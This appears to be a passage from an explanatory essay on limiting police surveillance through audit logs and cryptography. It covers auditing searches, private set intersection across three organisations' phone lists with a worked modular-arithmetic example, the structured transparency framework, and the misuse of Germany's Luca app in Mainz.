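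But somebody has to examine the log. If an auditor checks a random 1% of a police force's searches, an officer who makes 20 improper searches has about an 18% chance of having even one of them checked, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. AI could compare every entry with the case files, which would help a great deal against officers who stalk former partners. It would help less when the stated reason is misleading, as in the Texas search for a woman whom deputies described as missing.

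Bulk analysis creates another problem, because a single log entry can cover a whole city. Ranking residents by how likely they are to attend Saturday's march would count as one search, so auditors would have to examine the question and the people it affected, not just the number of searches. They would also need the power to act. Without it, even a perfect log of an abuse that the chief of police ordered may serve only as a historical record.

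### Three crime scenes

Besides recording access, encryption can let investigators learn the answer to an agreed question without seeing the data behind it. In 2010, FBI agents looking for bank robbers in the American West obtained more than 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers near four of the robbed banks, though they needed only the numbers of phones that had been near more than one.

Suppose a gang robs three shops. A phone company has the numbers of 40,000 phones that were near the first shop during the robbery. A shopping centre has 6,000 numbers from people who signed in to its Wi-Fi near the second, and a parking app has 900 from drivers near the third. The police want the numbers that appear on all three lists. If one company held all the lists, it could compare them and hand over the matches, but three organisations hold them, and none should share its customer list with the others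 or the police.

Scrambling each phone number in a standard way wouldn't be enough. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so the police could scramble every one of them and see which results matched. The three organisations therefore use secret keys, which they can apply in any order and still get the same result. Each treats a phone number as a large number *m* and raises it to a secret power, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime *p*. With the keys *a*, *b* and *c*,

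$$\left(\left(m^{a}\right)^{b}\right)^{c} \equiv \left(\left(m^{c}\right)^{a}\right)^{b} \equiv m^{abc} \pmod p$$

Take the toy values *m* = 2 and *p* = 23, with keys 3, 5 and 7. Applying the keys in that order turns 2 into 8, then 16, then 18. Applying 7 first, then 3, then 5 gives 13, then 12, then 18 again. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, which make it impractical to work back to a phone number without the keys. The comparison then goes as follows:

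1. Each organisation encrypts every number on its own list and shuffles the list.
2. It passes the list to the other two, who each add their own key and shuffle again.
3. The police receive three lists of fully encrypted codes and find that two codes appear on all of them.
4. The organisations remove their keys from those two codes, one after another, and the police learn two phone numbers.

If the organisations follow these steps and keep their keys secret, the police learn those two numbers, as well as the length of each list and how many codes any two lists share. They can't identify anyone else. The last organisation to remove its key would also see the two numbers, but designers can prevent this by giving the police a key that they remove last.

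This is a large improvement on handing over nearly 47,000 entries, but it doesn't guarantee that the two phones belong to robbers. If a city had a million phones and their owners moved independently, the expected number on all three lists by chance would be about 0.2 (1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.006 × 0.0009). The true figure could be higher because people's movements follow roads and working hours. A delivery driver might well appear on all three lists, so the police would still have to investigate before arresting anyone.

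### Who can change the question

Now suppose the three places are the sites of three demonstrations. The same steps reveal only the people who attended all of them. The encryption still keeps everyone else hidden, as guaranteed, but the police now have a list of the most committed protesters, who probably include the organisers. In Xu's theory, these are the people a government most wants to identify.

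The police could also use the system to investigate one person. If they persuaded the shopping centre and the parking app to submit lists containing only a journalist's number, the result would show whether her phone had been near the first location. They could repeat this with other numbers to reconstruct much of the list that the encryption was supposed to hide.

In 2020, Andrew Trask, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues used the term "structured transparency" for the goal of building systems that let people use information only for an agreed purpose. They divided this task into five parts.

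| Part | What it requires | In the phone example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who run the calculation can't see other people's raw data | The three keys hide the lists |
| Output privacy | The answer doesn't reveal more than intended | A rule forbids very short lists and repeated questions |
| Input verification | The data are genuine | Someone checks that each list matches the original log |
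| Output verification | The calculation was the agreed one | An auditor can confirm what the computers compared |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | The organisations withhold their keys unless a court approves the question |

Mathematics can provide much of what the first four parts require. It can also support the last by splitting the keys so that no official can act alone. But people still have to choose the keyholders, and mathematics can't make those keyholders independent of each other. If the government can order all three organisations to cooperate, or install its own officials in them, it effectively controls all three keys.

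During the pandemic, the German contact-tracing app Luca encrypted restaurant visitors' details so that nobody could read them unless the health authority and the restaurant both cooperated. In late 2021, police in Mainz were investigating a man's fatal fall after he left a restaurant. According to the app's makers, the health authority simulated an infection there and got the restaurant's agreement to release the data. The police used the data to contact 21 possible witnesses, although German law forbade this, and prosecutors later apologised. Nobody had to break the encryption, because the system was designed to release the data once both parties cooperated, and it did so even though the reason given was false.

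This kind of encryption also doesn't protect other copies of the same information. A police force that can buy location data for most phones in the city from a broker does not need three organisations' keys or a court's approval. It can search the raw data however it likes, so the limit on use holds only if there is also a limit on what the police may acquire.
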